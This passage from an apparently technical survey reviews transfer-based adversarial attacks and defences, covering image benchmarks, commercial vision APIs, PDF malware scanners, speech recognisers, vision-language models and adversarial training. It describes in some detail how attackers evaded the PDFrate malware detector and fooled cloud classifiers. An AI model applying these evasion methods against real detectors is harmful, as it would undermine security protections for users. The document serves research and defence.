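| DRA (retrained surrogate) | 48.6% | 51.1% |
| FIA (intermediate features) | 68.5% | 38.2% |
| Skip gradient method | 72.6% | 32.0% |
| LGV (longer training) | 74.8% | 31.8% |
| MBA (sampled weights) | 63.4% | 27.1% |

RFA and DRA look best with I-FGSM, but both weaken the combined attack. Wang and colleagues' finding that DRA is the strongest retraining method may therefore hold only for attackers who combine it with little else. MBA improves both I-FGSM and the combined attack. MBA and TA-Bench come from the same researchers, but MBA's strong results in Wang and colleagues' benchmark provide independent support.

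The choice of targets can be just as misleading. In TA-Bench, GAPF, a generator trained against a ResNet-152, reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 to about 7% and VGG-19 to about 6%, but ViT still classified 86% of the images correctly. A test on only the first two targets would have made the attack look almost perfect. The combined attack without a generator was more effective overall, reducing average accuracy across the ten targets to 31%, compared with 53% for GAPF.

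Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found generators to be the most successful kind of attack overall. They tested each iterative attack with only its core technique and used a larger budget, and only one of their undefended targets was a transformer. The two results are compatible, but neither shows that one kind of attack is better in general.

### Selecting the photographs

Li and colleagues tested 5,000 photographs that all ten networks classify correctly. This excludes errors the networks would make without an attack, but adding a network to the benchmark would require a new selection. They therefore report the targets' accuracy instead of a success rate, so that others can add a network without changing the photographs.

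Photographs selected because ten networks all classify them correctly are probably easier than average and further from the decision boundaries. An attack may have to change them more than it would randomly chosen ones, so the results may understate how often it would reverse a correct decision on harder images.

Few papers report how much their results vary by chance. Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks and found no statistical analysis in any of the original papers. They ran their own tests five times with 1,000 photographs. Sixteen attacks gave the same results each time because they involve no randomness, and the success rates of the other seven had standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points. These repeated tests measure only the randomness of the attacks. Using different photographs would add variation, as would training a new surrogate, which a non-adaptive attacker has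 to do.

### What the attacker would not have

Both TA-Bench and Zhao and colleagues' study share the usual assumption that the surrogate and the target learned from the same dataset.

Tests also often skip processing that a submitted image would go through, such as the resizing and cropping that many targets do before classification. When Li and colleagues included each target's usual processing, average accuracy under I-FGSM rose from 86.2% to 87.8%, or about an eighth fewer errors. The effect is small, but an attacker who doesn't know the processing cannot easily correct for it.

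Wang and colleagues note that several studies submit images with fractional colour values. A real attacker usually has to save the image as a file, which rounds the values to whole numbers. JPEG also discards some fine detail. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG files before testing them.

They also recommend using current model weights. The torchvision library, a common source of pretrained networks, now offers ResNets whose training included more data augmentation and made them more robust. A test on the older weights may overstate how vulnerable a current ResNet is. Training also affects how well a network works as a surrogate. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture, but when each was the surrogate for one attack on transformers in TA-Bench, the other networks' accuracy fell to 36%, 19% and 25% respectively.

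Tuning gives researchers a less visible advantage. Most attacks have settings, such as the layer to attack or the strength of a transformation, and researchers can choose the ones that work best on the targets. A non-adaptive attacker cannot do this because it requires querying the target. Li and colleagues tuned on 500 separate photographs, but used the same networks that later served as targets. When they tested the attacks on 15 further networks, their main conclusions held, although a different combination of attack and surrogate performed best.

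*S4ST* (2024) avoids the problem by tuning an attack on the surrogate alone. In place of the unknown success rate, it uses "self-transferability", averaged over 12 basic image transformations at various strengths. During the search for good settings, this measure largely tracked the attack's actual success on 14 other models. A non-adaptive attacker could use the same procedure, since it requires no outputs from the target.

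### What a credible test must report

A test of a non-adaptive attack should report at least the following:

- **The data behind both models.** Readers need to know how many training images the surrogate and the target share, and whether the rest come from the same source. To match the definition, the attacker's sample has to be separate from the owner's.
- **Results before and after the attack.** For each target, the report should give the number of images that stayed right, stayed wrong, became wrong and became right. With these four numbers, readers can calculate every measure based on true labels, including s.
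- **A test with random noise.** The noise should be as large as the attack's changes, on the same images and targets.
- **Several budgets.** Results at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would show whether an attack depends on large changes. A measure of the typical change should accompany them.
- **Computing cost.** The report should state the number of gradient computations or the running time per image, and compare the attack with a strong combination of older techniques at the same cost.
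- **The path to the target.** This includes the exact version of the model weights, the file format of the images, and the target's own processing.
- **The choice of settings.** The researchers should fix them before the attack meets any of the targets in the final test.
- **Variation.** At a success rate of 40%, testing 1,000 images leaves a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and 100 images leave almost 10. The report should also show how much the result changes when the attacker trains a new surrogate on a new sample.

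## Does it work against deployed systems and outside image classification?

Almost all the success rates so far come from public image networks trained on the same photographs as their surrogates. Companies that sell image recognition don't reveal their training data or architecture. Malware authors, meanwhile, can't change a file as freely as an attacker can change a photograph.

### Commercial image services

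In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. For object recognition, they trained surrogates on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes. For telling men from women, they used 10,000 face photographs from a public collection and left out Google, which doesn't offer this function.

Most surrogates were ResNets of three depths, and a few were VGG or Inception networks. Some were pretrained on all of ImageNet, and some were trained on augmented or adversarial images. Combining the surrogates with nine attack methods gave 180 settings, each tested on 200 photographs per task. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255, which is large enough for people to notice some noise.

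The attack was non-adaptive because it didn't use the services' answers to craft the images. But nobody outside these companies knows whether ImageNet resembles their training data, so the attacker couldn't count on having data from the same distribution, as the definition allows. Mao and colleagues cite Amazon's statement that it has access to billions of images a day and keeps learning from new ones.

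Scoring the attacks was difficult because each service returns a list of labels from its own vocabulary, each with a confidence. For one photograph of a baseball, Rekognition returned "Sports" and "Sphere" with more confidence than "Baseball". Mao and colleagues therefore decided by hand which labels counted as correct for each class, and ignored labels below a confidence of 50% (Google and AWS) or 10% (Aliyun and Baidu). They counted an error when no correct label remained. Separately, they counted a match when the surrogate's wrong label appeared in the list, even if a correct label did too.

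The table gives the results for object recognition. The first two columns of figures are averages over all attacks on ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Errors | Matches | Errors under random noise that fooled the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The averages on the face photographs were between 3% and 12%. Mao and colleagues discourage ranking the services by these figures, which depend on the chosen classes, the thresholds and the handmade lists.

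#### The noise result

For the last column, Mao and colleagues raised or lowered every colour value by 0.1 at random, up to 1,000 times per photograph, until the result fooled the surrogate. This method caused more errors on every service than the average attack did, even though it uses no gradient.

That comparison is a little unfair to the attacks, since several of the nine make only the smallest change that fools the surrogate. FGSM is a better match because, like the noise, it moves nearly every colour value by the full budget. According to the study's regression, FGSM's error rate was about 7 percentage points above average. If that advantage was the same on every service, FGSM caused errors on roughly 30% of the images on Google, 26% on Baidu and 14% on each of the other two, still fewer than the noise caused.

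Mao and colleagues conclude that the overall length of the change (its ℓ2 norm) drives transfer. Across the attacks, the correlation between this length and the error rate exceeded 0.8, while for the largest change to any pixel it was at most 0.41. These results could also mean that the services make mistakes on noisy pictures whatever the direction of the noise, and that the surrogate's gradient contributed little. The surrogate had some influence, because the researchers used it to choose which noise to keep. If they submitted only the noise that fooled it, they also selected the photographs that are easiest to disturb. The comparison doesn't include noise that no surrogate had screened, which would show whether the gradient mattered.

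The study doesn't correct its error rates for mistakes the service would make without an attack. This may explain another of its findings, that photographs the surrogate misclassifies even before perturbation make better adversarial examples. These photographs may be hard for both the surrogate and the service.

#### Agreement and disagreement with laboratory tests

Single-step attacks worked better than their iterative versions, as they had in laboratory experiments. FGSM caused about 7 points more errors than PGD with ResNet surrogates and 15 points more with VGG surrogates. The iterative attacks tested were older ones, without the momentum or image transformations that later made iterative methods transfer well.

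Several other laboratory findings did not hold up.

- **Simpler surrogates.** Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates transfer better. On the services, the depth of the ResNet made no difference for objects, though the shallowest did best on faces. Among VGG networks, the one with 16 layers caused almost 8 points more errors than those with 11, 13 or 19. The two studies measure different things, since Demontis and colleagues mostly varied regularisation and Mao and colleagues varied depth.
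- **The best architecture.** An earlier study had found that adversarial examples from VGG networks transfer to all kinds of target, while those from other networks rarely leave their own family. No family dominated on the services.
- **Pretraining.** Starting from an ImageNet network made the surrogates about 5% more accurate. It lowered the error rate for objects by 2 points but raised the match rate by 2 points, and on faces it helped in both directions. If greater similarity to the target simply improved transfer, errors and matches should have moved together.
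- **Targeted attacks.** Earlier work held that these almost never transfer. Mao and colleagues treat their match rates of 3% to 10% as evidence against this. I would not lean on it, because a service that returns many labels may list the wrong one for the unaltered photograph too.

The attacker's confidence on the surrogate predicted success well when measured as the gap between the probabilities of the surrogate's top two labels, but poorly when measured as the gap between their raw scores. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a constant greater than 1 widens the gap between them without changing any decision, so a large gap in raw scores may mean very little.

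The target service explained about 64% of the variation in error rates between settings, and the attack method explained another 24%. Pretraining and the treatment of the training data together explained 1%. An attacker can't control how robust the service is, so the method is the most important factor they can control. These figures describe the services as they were in 2022 or earlier, and the owners may have replaced the models since.

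### Malicious documents

A malware author doesn't need to deceive a human eye, so the altered file may look very different from the original as long as it still opens and the malicious part still works. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF scanners, also points out that an attacker can guess a good deal about the training data, since a PDF malware detector must have learned from harmless and malicious PDFs.

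Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on classifiers that count how often certain keywords occur in a PDF file. Removing an object from such a file can corrupt it, but adding objects is easy, so they allowed only additions. With x as the original keyword counts and x̃ as the altered ones, the budget becomes

x̃ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every keyword i, and Σᵢ (x̃ᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ d_max

where d_max is the largest number of keywords the attacker may add, up to 50 in their experiments.

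This rule makes the attack weaker but can make transfer easier. In the worked example with four features, suppose the attacker may only raise features, and the sum of the changes is limited. The surrogate's weights are 1.6, 1.3, −0.7 and −0.4, so the attacker puts the whole change into the third feature, which lowers the surrogate's score fastest. The target's weights are 2, 1, −1 and 0.5, so a white-box attacker would do the same. The surrogate has the wrong sign on the fourth feature, which reduced the FGSM attack's effect by 22%. Here that error doesn't matter unless the third feature reaches a limit, because the attacker needs to know only which feature is best, not the sign of every weight.

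Biggio and colleagues found that an attacker with full knowledge of a linear classifier could evade it almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords, at a threshold that raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. The attack mostly raised one keyword count to its limit and then moved on to the next. The success rate was only slightly lower with surrogates trained on just 100 files. The plain gradient attack worked much less well against neural networks, even with full knowledge, because their output is almost flat far from the decision boundary. Against these networks, the attack needed the extra term that rewards resemblance to legitimate files.

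In the main experiment the target labeled the 100 files, which makes the attack adaptive. However, the researchers report similar results with the true labels, because the targets had classified almost all the files correctly. That version is close to a non-adaptive attack, since the 100 files came from the same collection as the target's 500 training files but did not overlap with them. The attacker still knew the features and the type of classifier. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware, gives its limited-knowledge attacker the same knowledge.

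#### An attack on a scanner in use

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked PDFrate, a public website that rated uploaded PDF files using a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. The rating was the percentage of trees that classified the file as malicious. PDFrate's designers had trained the attacked model on 5,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious files from a public archive.

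Šrndić and Laskov gathered the same number of files from other sources for the attacker without this archive. The malicious files were uploads to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many scanners, and the harmless ones came from web searches. None of the labels came from PDFrate.

The surrogate was a support vector machine, because a random forest has no gradient to follow. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* recommends, as a general rule, computing the attack on a smoother surrogate than the target. A simpler method, mimicry, gave a malicious file the measurable properties of a harmless one. For each malicious file, the attacker tried imitating 30 harmless files and submitted only the version that best evaded the local classifier.

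The researchers used 100 malicious files that PDFrate had seen in training. Before the attack, all but 3 had a score of 100%.

| The attacker's data | Local classifier | Method | Median score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected independently | Support vector machine | Mimicry | 42% |
| Collected independently | Support vector machine | Gradient attack | 34% |
| Collected independently | Random forest, like the target | Mimicry | 37% |
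| The target's training set | Support vector machine | Gradient attack | 29% |
| The target's training set | Random forest, like the target | Mimicry | 28% |

Giving the attacker the owner's training data lowered the median score under the gradient attack by only 5 points more than training the surrogate on independent data. This is surprising because the independently trained surrogate was 99.5% accurate on data like its own but only 61% accurate on the owner's archive, where guessing would give 50%. It labelled more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files harmless before the attack began. One likely reason the attack still worked is that it also pulls each file towards real harmless files, which have much in common whatever their source.

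PDFrate gave percentages but no verdict. If a user had set the cutoff at 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in every row except the first.

An attacker with independently collected data could not have predicted PDFrate's scores. A local random forest trained on that data gave the mimicry files a median score of 18%, about half of what PDFrate gave them. When the forest was trained on the owner's data instead, its estimate of 29% was nearly exact.

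Šrndić and Laskov gave the supposedly uninformed attacker some help in two ways. They scaled the features with averages from the owner's archive, which this attacker wouldn't have. They also worked out how PDFrate computes some features by submitting test files and reading the details it returned, so the preparation involved queries even though the gradient attack ran offline.

#### From numbers to a working file

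An attacker can save the pixel values from an image attack almost as they are, but a malware attack computes feature values that may not match any possible file. Šrndić and Laskov knew 135 of PDFrate's 202 features and could change 68 of them, about half of which they could only increase. Many features also depend on each other, since adding pages makes the file larger and shifts the position of everything after them. For one file, the attack computed a size of −426,760 bytes, while the file the researchers built was 26,782 bytes.

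The attack kept the files working by adding content that PDFrate counted but PDF readers skip. A separate analysis service confirmed that every altered file was still malicious. The attack depended on a weakness of PDFrate, which searched the raw file for patterns instead of parsing it as a PDF reader does.

An attack that works on feature values can fail when the attacker has to build a real file with those values. PDFrate's designers simulated an attack by directly changing the values of the most important features, which badly reduced the detector's accuracy. Šrndić and Laskov repeated the simulation and saw a similar drop, but when they built real files with those values, the attack hardly worked. An evasion rate measured on feature values alone can therefore be far too high. The same applies to network traffic, because a malicious packet must still contain a valid exploit, as Biggio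 and colleagues note.

PDFrate was also an unusually easy target because its designers had published most of its features and the model stayed the same throughout. Šrndić and Laskov say that better-known detectors use features that outsiders don't know or can't easily control.

### Speech recognition

Most attacks on speech recognisers are targeted, meaning they try to make the system transcribe a sentence the attacker chose when the recording sounds like something else. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey, reports that most papers on such attacks don't test transfer, and that in those that do, attacks computed from gradients have largely failed to transfer.

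In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why attacks transfer poorly between speech recognisers. They began with DeepSpeech, which researchers often attack, and got a transfer rate of 0% whatever they changed. They then built a much smaller recogniser that only recognised the spoken digits one to nine.

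The program cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and summarises the frequencies in each with a fixed set of filters (MFCC). A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one frame to the next, assigns a letter to each frame. The program then merges repeated letters to form words, so "hheellllo" becomes "hello".

The researchers trained five copies with the same data and settings, computed adversarial recordings on each, and tested them on the other four. They then changed one part at a time and repeated the test.

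| Version of the recogniser | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Original version | 42% |
| Pictures of digits instead of recordings | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of the MFCC filters | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a letter per frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

The form of the output seems to matter most. To produce a chosen sentence, the attack has to get every word right. If each word transferred independently 42% of the time, a five-word sentence would transfer 1.3% of the time. Even at 90% per word, a ten-word sentence would transfer only 35% of the time. An untargeted attack doesn't have this problem, because it needs only one wrong word to succeed, but Abdullah and colleagues measured only targeted transfer.

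I doubt that the second row supports their conclusion that attacks on pictures transfer less well than attacks on sound. They cut each picture into rows, joined the rows into one long line and fed it to a recogniser designed for audio. This put vertically neighbouring pixels far apart, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary image networks.

The attacker in these tests also had the target's training data and architecture, and could make changes of any size. An attacker with only a separate sample of recordings would presumably have done worse than 42%.

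#### Disputes over the cause

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) attributes poor transfer more to the attacks than to the recognisers. It argues that earlier adversarial recordings were fitted too closely to DeepSpeech, and that making the changes robust matters more than using a similar model. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that transferred from an open recogniser to the commercial service iFlytek after its inventors made the recordings withstand random noise. Averaging over altered copies similarly improves transfer between image networks. The two explanations are compatible, since a fragile change is even less likely to survive when every frame has to be recognised as the attacker intends.

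Results on newer speech recognisers matter more here than this dispute. Many of these recognisers use self-supervised learning, in which a network learns first from recordings without transcripts and then from transcribed speech. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) reports targeted adversarial examples that transfer between such models. A closely related paper, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, describes these models as uniquely affected. They still output whole sentences, so long outputs don't always prevent transfer, and Abdullah and colleagues' near-zero transfer rates shouldn't be taken as a general property of speech.

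Speaker recognition is a related task in which the system outputs either a name or a yes or no. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) computed adversarial voices on two source systems and tested them on target systems that differed in type, settings and training data. The voices transferred less often the more the target differed from the source, and a different training dataset was enough on its own to reduce transfer. Controlled tests with images found a similar drop when the training data differed.

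### Vision-language models

A vision-language model writes answers to questions about pictures. It usually contains an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into a list of numbers for the language part to use. Several good encoders are public. An attacker can change a picture until a public encoder gives it nearly the same numbers as some other picture, then submit the changed picture to a closed model, hoping that its encoder will also give the two pictures similar numbers.

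Attacking a closed model through an open encoder resembles the guide-image attack by Sun and colleagues, but it assumes less about the data than the non-adaptive definition does. The attacker doesn't train the open encoder on known samples of the closed model's data, and usually can't tell how much the two training sets overlap. A high transfer rate would show that the two encoders represent images similarly, but not what an attacker can achieve by sampling the target's distribution, because overlapping web data or a shared public encoder could produce the same result.

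Scoring attacks is even harder when a model describes a picture in free text than when it returns a list of labels, as it did for Mao and colleagues. A description can be partly wrong, so the evaluator has to decide how wrong it must be for the attack to count as a success. The evaluator must also judge the description of the unaltered picture by the same standard, or the model's ordinary mistakes will again be counted as successful attacks. Attacks on a language model's safety training are a separate subject with a different measure of success.

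### What makes the difference between domains

| Domain | What makes transfer easier | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial image services | Freedom to change every pixel, and services that are sensitive to noise | Unknown training data, unfamiliar labels, and several labels per answer |
| PDF malware | Only two classes, no need to hide the change from people, and well-known features | The file has to keep working, and the attacker may control few features |
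| Speech recognition | Self-supervised training | Long outputs that have to be right throughout |
| Speaker recognition | A short output | Differences in system type and training data |
| Vision-language models | Public encoders that may resemble the target's | Unknown training data, and no fixed list of wrong answers |

The attacker's goal explains much of the contrast between malware and speech. A malware author wants a malicious file to be classified as "harmless". With two classes, that is the only possible error on such a file, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. Someone who wants a speech recogniser to produce a certain sentence has to get one output out of an enormous number. When Abdullah and colleagues reduced the choice to one of nine labels for the whole recording, nearly every attack transferred.

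A rough surrogate may be enough to attack a document classifier, because the attacker can make large changes to a few features and the surrogate only has to identify those few. An image attacker usually makes small changes across the whole image, so a surrogate helps only if it gets the direction right for many pixels at once. This difference would explain why 100 files sufficed for Biggio and colleagues, and why a surrogate with 61% accuracy was still useful against PDFrate. But the attacker has to know which features the classifier measures. Šrndić and Laskov found that knowing the features mattered more than having the training data, and they left attacks without knowledge of the features to future work.

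## What protects a model against transferred attacks?

Operators of online models often cap the number of queries per user and watch for suspicious sequences of queries. Neither measure stops a non-adaptive attack, because the attacker sends the target only the finished adversarial example, which would get through even a limit of one query per user. Fenaux and colleagues therefore consider defending the model itself the most promising strategy. A cap still limits how many adversarial examples one account can submit, which matters when few of them transfer, but it restricts honest users just as much.

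A non-adaptive attack involves no series of queries for an operator to detect, but the operator can still check each input individually for signs of tampering. According to Kurakin and colleagues, such detectors work only if the attacker is unaware of them or the attack is weak, because a stronger attack can fool the detector and the classifier together. A non-adaptive attacker who suspects that there is a detector could train a local one and attack it together with the surrogate.

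### Gradient masking

The best-known way to make the model itself harder to fool is adversarial training. Ideally, the owner looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even for the worst change within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x̃, y) ]

Finding the worst change to each image takes many gradient steps, and therefore a lot of computation for large networks. Early adversarial training on ImageNet used a single step instead, towards the label the model gave the lowest probability. An Inception v3 network trained this way resisted single-step attacks. Its developers expected it to resist transferred attacks too, because iterative attacks rarely transferred at the time.

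Tramèr and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 16/256. They ran the same single-step attack on the target and on an ordinary Inception v4.

| Target | Error without an attack | White-box attack | Attack transferred from Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% |
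| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% |

The attacker does better against the adversarially trained networks with another model's gradient than with the target's own. This is unexpected, since access to the target's gradient should help, as it does with the ordinary networks. The cause is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the target's gradient no longer leads to them.

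Single-step training allows this because the network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface around each photograph so that the single step goes in a useless direction. Suppose the target's loss is 0.2 at the photograph. To the right, it dips to 0.1 after one unit, then reaches 3 at 16 units. To the left, it rises to 0.3 and stays there. The target's gradient points left, so FGSM moves 16 units left and reaches a loss of only 0.3. The gradient of a surrogate without the dip points right, so its adversarial example lands where the target's loss is 3.

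The networks' measured behaviour fits this account. A single-step attack reached about 19% of an iterative attack's loss on the ordinary Inception v3, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average input gradient was larger after adversarial training (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss surface had not simply become flat. When Tramèr and colleagues used half the allowed perturbation for a random step before computing the gradient, the adversarially trained network's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached 58.3%, so a random first step away from the photograph helped the attack more than one that followed the network's own gradient.

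A network with a masked gradient also makes a poor surrogate for a single-step attack. The ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of the examples computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 39.2% of those computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

Some defences deliberately mask gradients, for instance by replacing smooth units with hard thresholds. Kurakin and colleagues explain that this disrupts the attacker's optimisation but leaves the decision boundaries roughly where they were, so adversarial examples computed on another model still cross them.

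### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues address this by training the network partly on adversarial examples made against other models, whose parameters stay fixed. The network cannot distort those models' gradients, so it can lower its loss on these examples only by classifying them better. They call this ensemble adversarial training, although the result is a single network.

In each training batch, they replaced half of the images with single-step adversarial examples from either the network in training or one of the fixed models, chosen at random. An owner can compute the fixed models' gradients in advance, but training still takes longer. The Inception v3 needed 280 passes over the data, compared with 187 for ordinary adversarial training, partly because the batches were smaller.

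Tramèr and colleagues tested the models with adversarial examples computed on three networks that they had not used in training, and on all three together. They used five attack methods on each of these four sources, for a total of 20 transferred attacks. The last column shows the error rate under the most successful one.

| Training of Inception ResNet v2 | Error without an attack | White-box single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
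|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 0.6 percentage points. The worst attack raised the undefended network's error rate by 24.8 points, the adversarially trained network's by 14.7 points and the ensemble adversarially trained network's by 6.8 points.

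The same method lowered Inception v3's worst error from 40.8% after ordinary adversarial training to 34.0%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 points. Adding a third fixed model reduced the worst error only slightly more, to 33.4%, while the error rate under the white-box single-step attack rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that more varied fixed models add little.

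The most successful attacks in this test were versions of FGSM. Many of the methods that now transfer best did not exist at the time, so 27.0% is not an estimate of how the network would do against current attacks.

#### A guarantee and its limit

Training on some attacks and facing another resembles domain adaptation, where a model learns from several sources of data and then has to work on a new one. Tramèr and colleagues use a theorem from that field. Let A₁ to A_k be the distributions of adversarial examples from the training attacks, and A* the distribution from a future attack. With N training examples, the following holds for every model h of the chosen architecture with probability at least 1 − δ:

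R(h, A*) ≤ R̂(h, A_train) + disc + 2·R_N + O(√(ln(1/δ)/N))

R is the average loss on the future attack and R̂ the average loss measured on the training attacks. R_N is a measure of how flexible the architecture is, and it shrinks as N grows. The remaining term is the discrepancy between old and new attacks:

disc = (1/k) · Σᵢ max over h₁, h₂ of | P_Aᵢ[h₁ = h₂] − P_A*[h₁ = h₂] |

P[h₁ = h₂] is the probability that two models give an adversarial example the same label. For each training attack, the formula uses the two models whose rate of agreement changes most between that attack and the future one. If the discrepancy is small, a model that does well on the training attacks also does well on the future attack, on average. The future attack doesn't have to stay within the same perturbation budget.

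But the owner cannot compute the discrepancy, because A* is unknown. It may also be large for flexible networks. If the architecture allows two networks that agree on all images from the training attacks and disagree on all images from the new one, the discrepancy is 1, and a bound above 1 on an error rate guarantees nothing. Tramèr and colleagues consider stronger formal guarantees out of reach for tasks the size of ImageNet, and rely on experiments there.

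### Average and worst case in the 2017 competition

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 finished first among 70 defences in the opening development round of Google Brain's competition. It classified 95.3% of the altered images correctly, and 97.9% of the unaltered ones, which the organisers had chosen to be easy. Tramèr and colleagues then published it, and many teams built their own defences on it. Kurakin and colleagues give these results from the final:

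| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy against the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble-trained network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning team trained a separate network, D, to predict the attacker's change and subtract it from the image:

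x̂ = x̃ − D(x̃)

D learned to make the cleaned image x̂ produce nearly the same features in the classifier's upper layers as the original photograph. Its training set contained 20,000 photographs altered with FGSM and I-FGSM on many models.

The average is a poor measure of how well a defence handles a single strong attack. The published scores imply that each defence's average covered 145 attacks, so a defence that failed on every image from one attack would lose only 0.7 points. The attacks also included weak ones and targeted ones, and a targeted attack that fails may leave the correct label in place.

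No defence classified more than 53.6% of the images correctly under the most effective attack against it. The defence that reached 53.6% changed images at random before passing them to the ensemble-trained network. Tramèr and colleagues note that some of the attacks were white-box attacks on that network, so the most effective attack was not always a transferred one.

A non-adaptive attacker doesn't know which attack will work best against the target. The winning attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, but it fooled the hardest defence only 13.6% of the time. Every attack had at least one defence that it fooled no more than about 34% of the time. The defender's worst case therefore shows what an attacker could achieve with a lucky or well-informed choice of attack, and a real attacker with one attempt would often do worse.

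### Accuracy with and without an attack

Defences have to be judged by their ordinary accuracy as well, because most inputs may come from honest users. In Fenaux and colleagues' experiments, defended CIFAR-10 models misclassified 12.3% of unaltered images on average, compared with 6.0% for undefended ones. Under VNI-FGSM, with an attacker who picks the better kind of surrogate for each, the rates were 29.5% and 85.6%. If a is the share of inputs that come from attackers, the defended model makes fewer errors when

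12.3(1 − a) + 29.5a < 6.0(1 − a) + 85.6a

which holds for a above about 10%. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives about 16%. It treats all errors as equally costly, though. If an error that an attacker causes is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary one, the defence pays off when far fewer inputs are malicious.

An owner who cares only about transferred attacks may be able to avoid most of this loss of accuracy. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker uses a publicly available surrogate, and trains the target to resist attacks from such models. The team tested this defense with 24 public models and 11 attack methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Under the strongest transferred attack on ImageNet, their model classified 62% of images correctly, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. It did so with "almost no loss" of accuracy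 on ordinary images.

The assumption fits an attacker who downloads a public surrogate better than it fits one who trains a private surrogate on data from the target's training distribution. Sitawarin and colleagues' defence may still help against a private surrogate if it resembles the public ones. As with ensemble adversarial training, the protection depends on how closely the future attack resembles those used in training.

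#### Several models trained separately

Another approach is to average the outputs of several models, in the hope that an adversarial example won't fool enough of them at once. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) compares two ways of doing this. In an ordinary ensemble, every model trained on all of CIFAR-10. In the distributed version, each model trained on its own share of the images, with its own learning rate and other settings and a randomly chosen architecture and training algorithm.

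The attacks used several surrogates at once and had a budget of 8/255. The results are averages over three related attacks.

| Members | Ordinary ensemble, without an attack | Ordinary ensemble, under attack | Distributed, without an attack | Distributed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 31% | 85% | 66% |
| 5 | 94% | 35% | 85% | 67% |
| 7 | 94% | 37% | 82% | 73% |

With seven members, distributed training costs 12 points of ordinary accuracy, probably because each member sees only a seventh of the images.

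Andreina and colleagues' formula for the figures under attack measures how often the label stays the same, so an image that the group already misclassified counts in its favour if the wrong label doesn't change. Up to 18 of the distributed group's 73 points could come from such images, which would leave 55% classified correctly. The ordinary ensemble could classify at most 43% correctly, even if the attack corrected all of its original mistakes. The distributed group is therefore more accurate under attack, but the gap may be much smaller than 36 points.

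The study also used a regression to estimate which kinds of variety matter. Giving each member its own learning rate, momentum and weight decay accounted for about 35 points, and each additional member for about 3. Different architectures, training algorithms and learning-rate schedules made no significant difference. The architecture result is surprising because attackers often have more trouble fooling a model whose architecture differs from their surrogate's.

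The 35 points may not come from the settings, however, because the members of the distributed groups also share no training images, unlike those of the ordinary ensembles. If a surrogate works partly by picking up quirks of a shared training set, splitting the data would itself reduce transfer. Separating the two effects would require members with different settings but the same images. On FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, about 95% of the ordinary ensembles' labels already survived the attacks, and individual settings added only 0.3 points, which was not significant.

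### Cleaning the input

Input purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the attacker's change from the image before classification. With purifier g and classifier f, the system outputs f(g(x)) for an input image x. Simple purifiers include JPEG compression and the mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of its surroundings. Newer ones such as DiffPure add random noise to the image and use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove both the noise and the attacker's change.

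In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, the gradient-based attack GRA succeeded on 73.6% of images against the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, compared with 5.9% for I-FGSM. The rates for GRA and I-FGSM were 75.4% and 42.3% against a purifier called NRP, and 41.3% and 8.7% against DiffPure.

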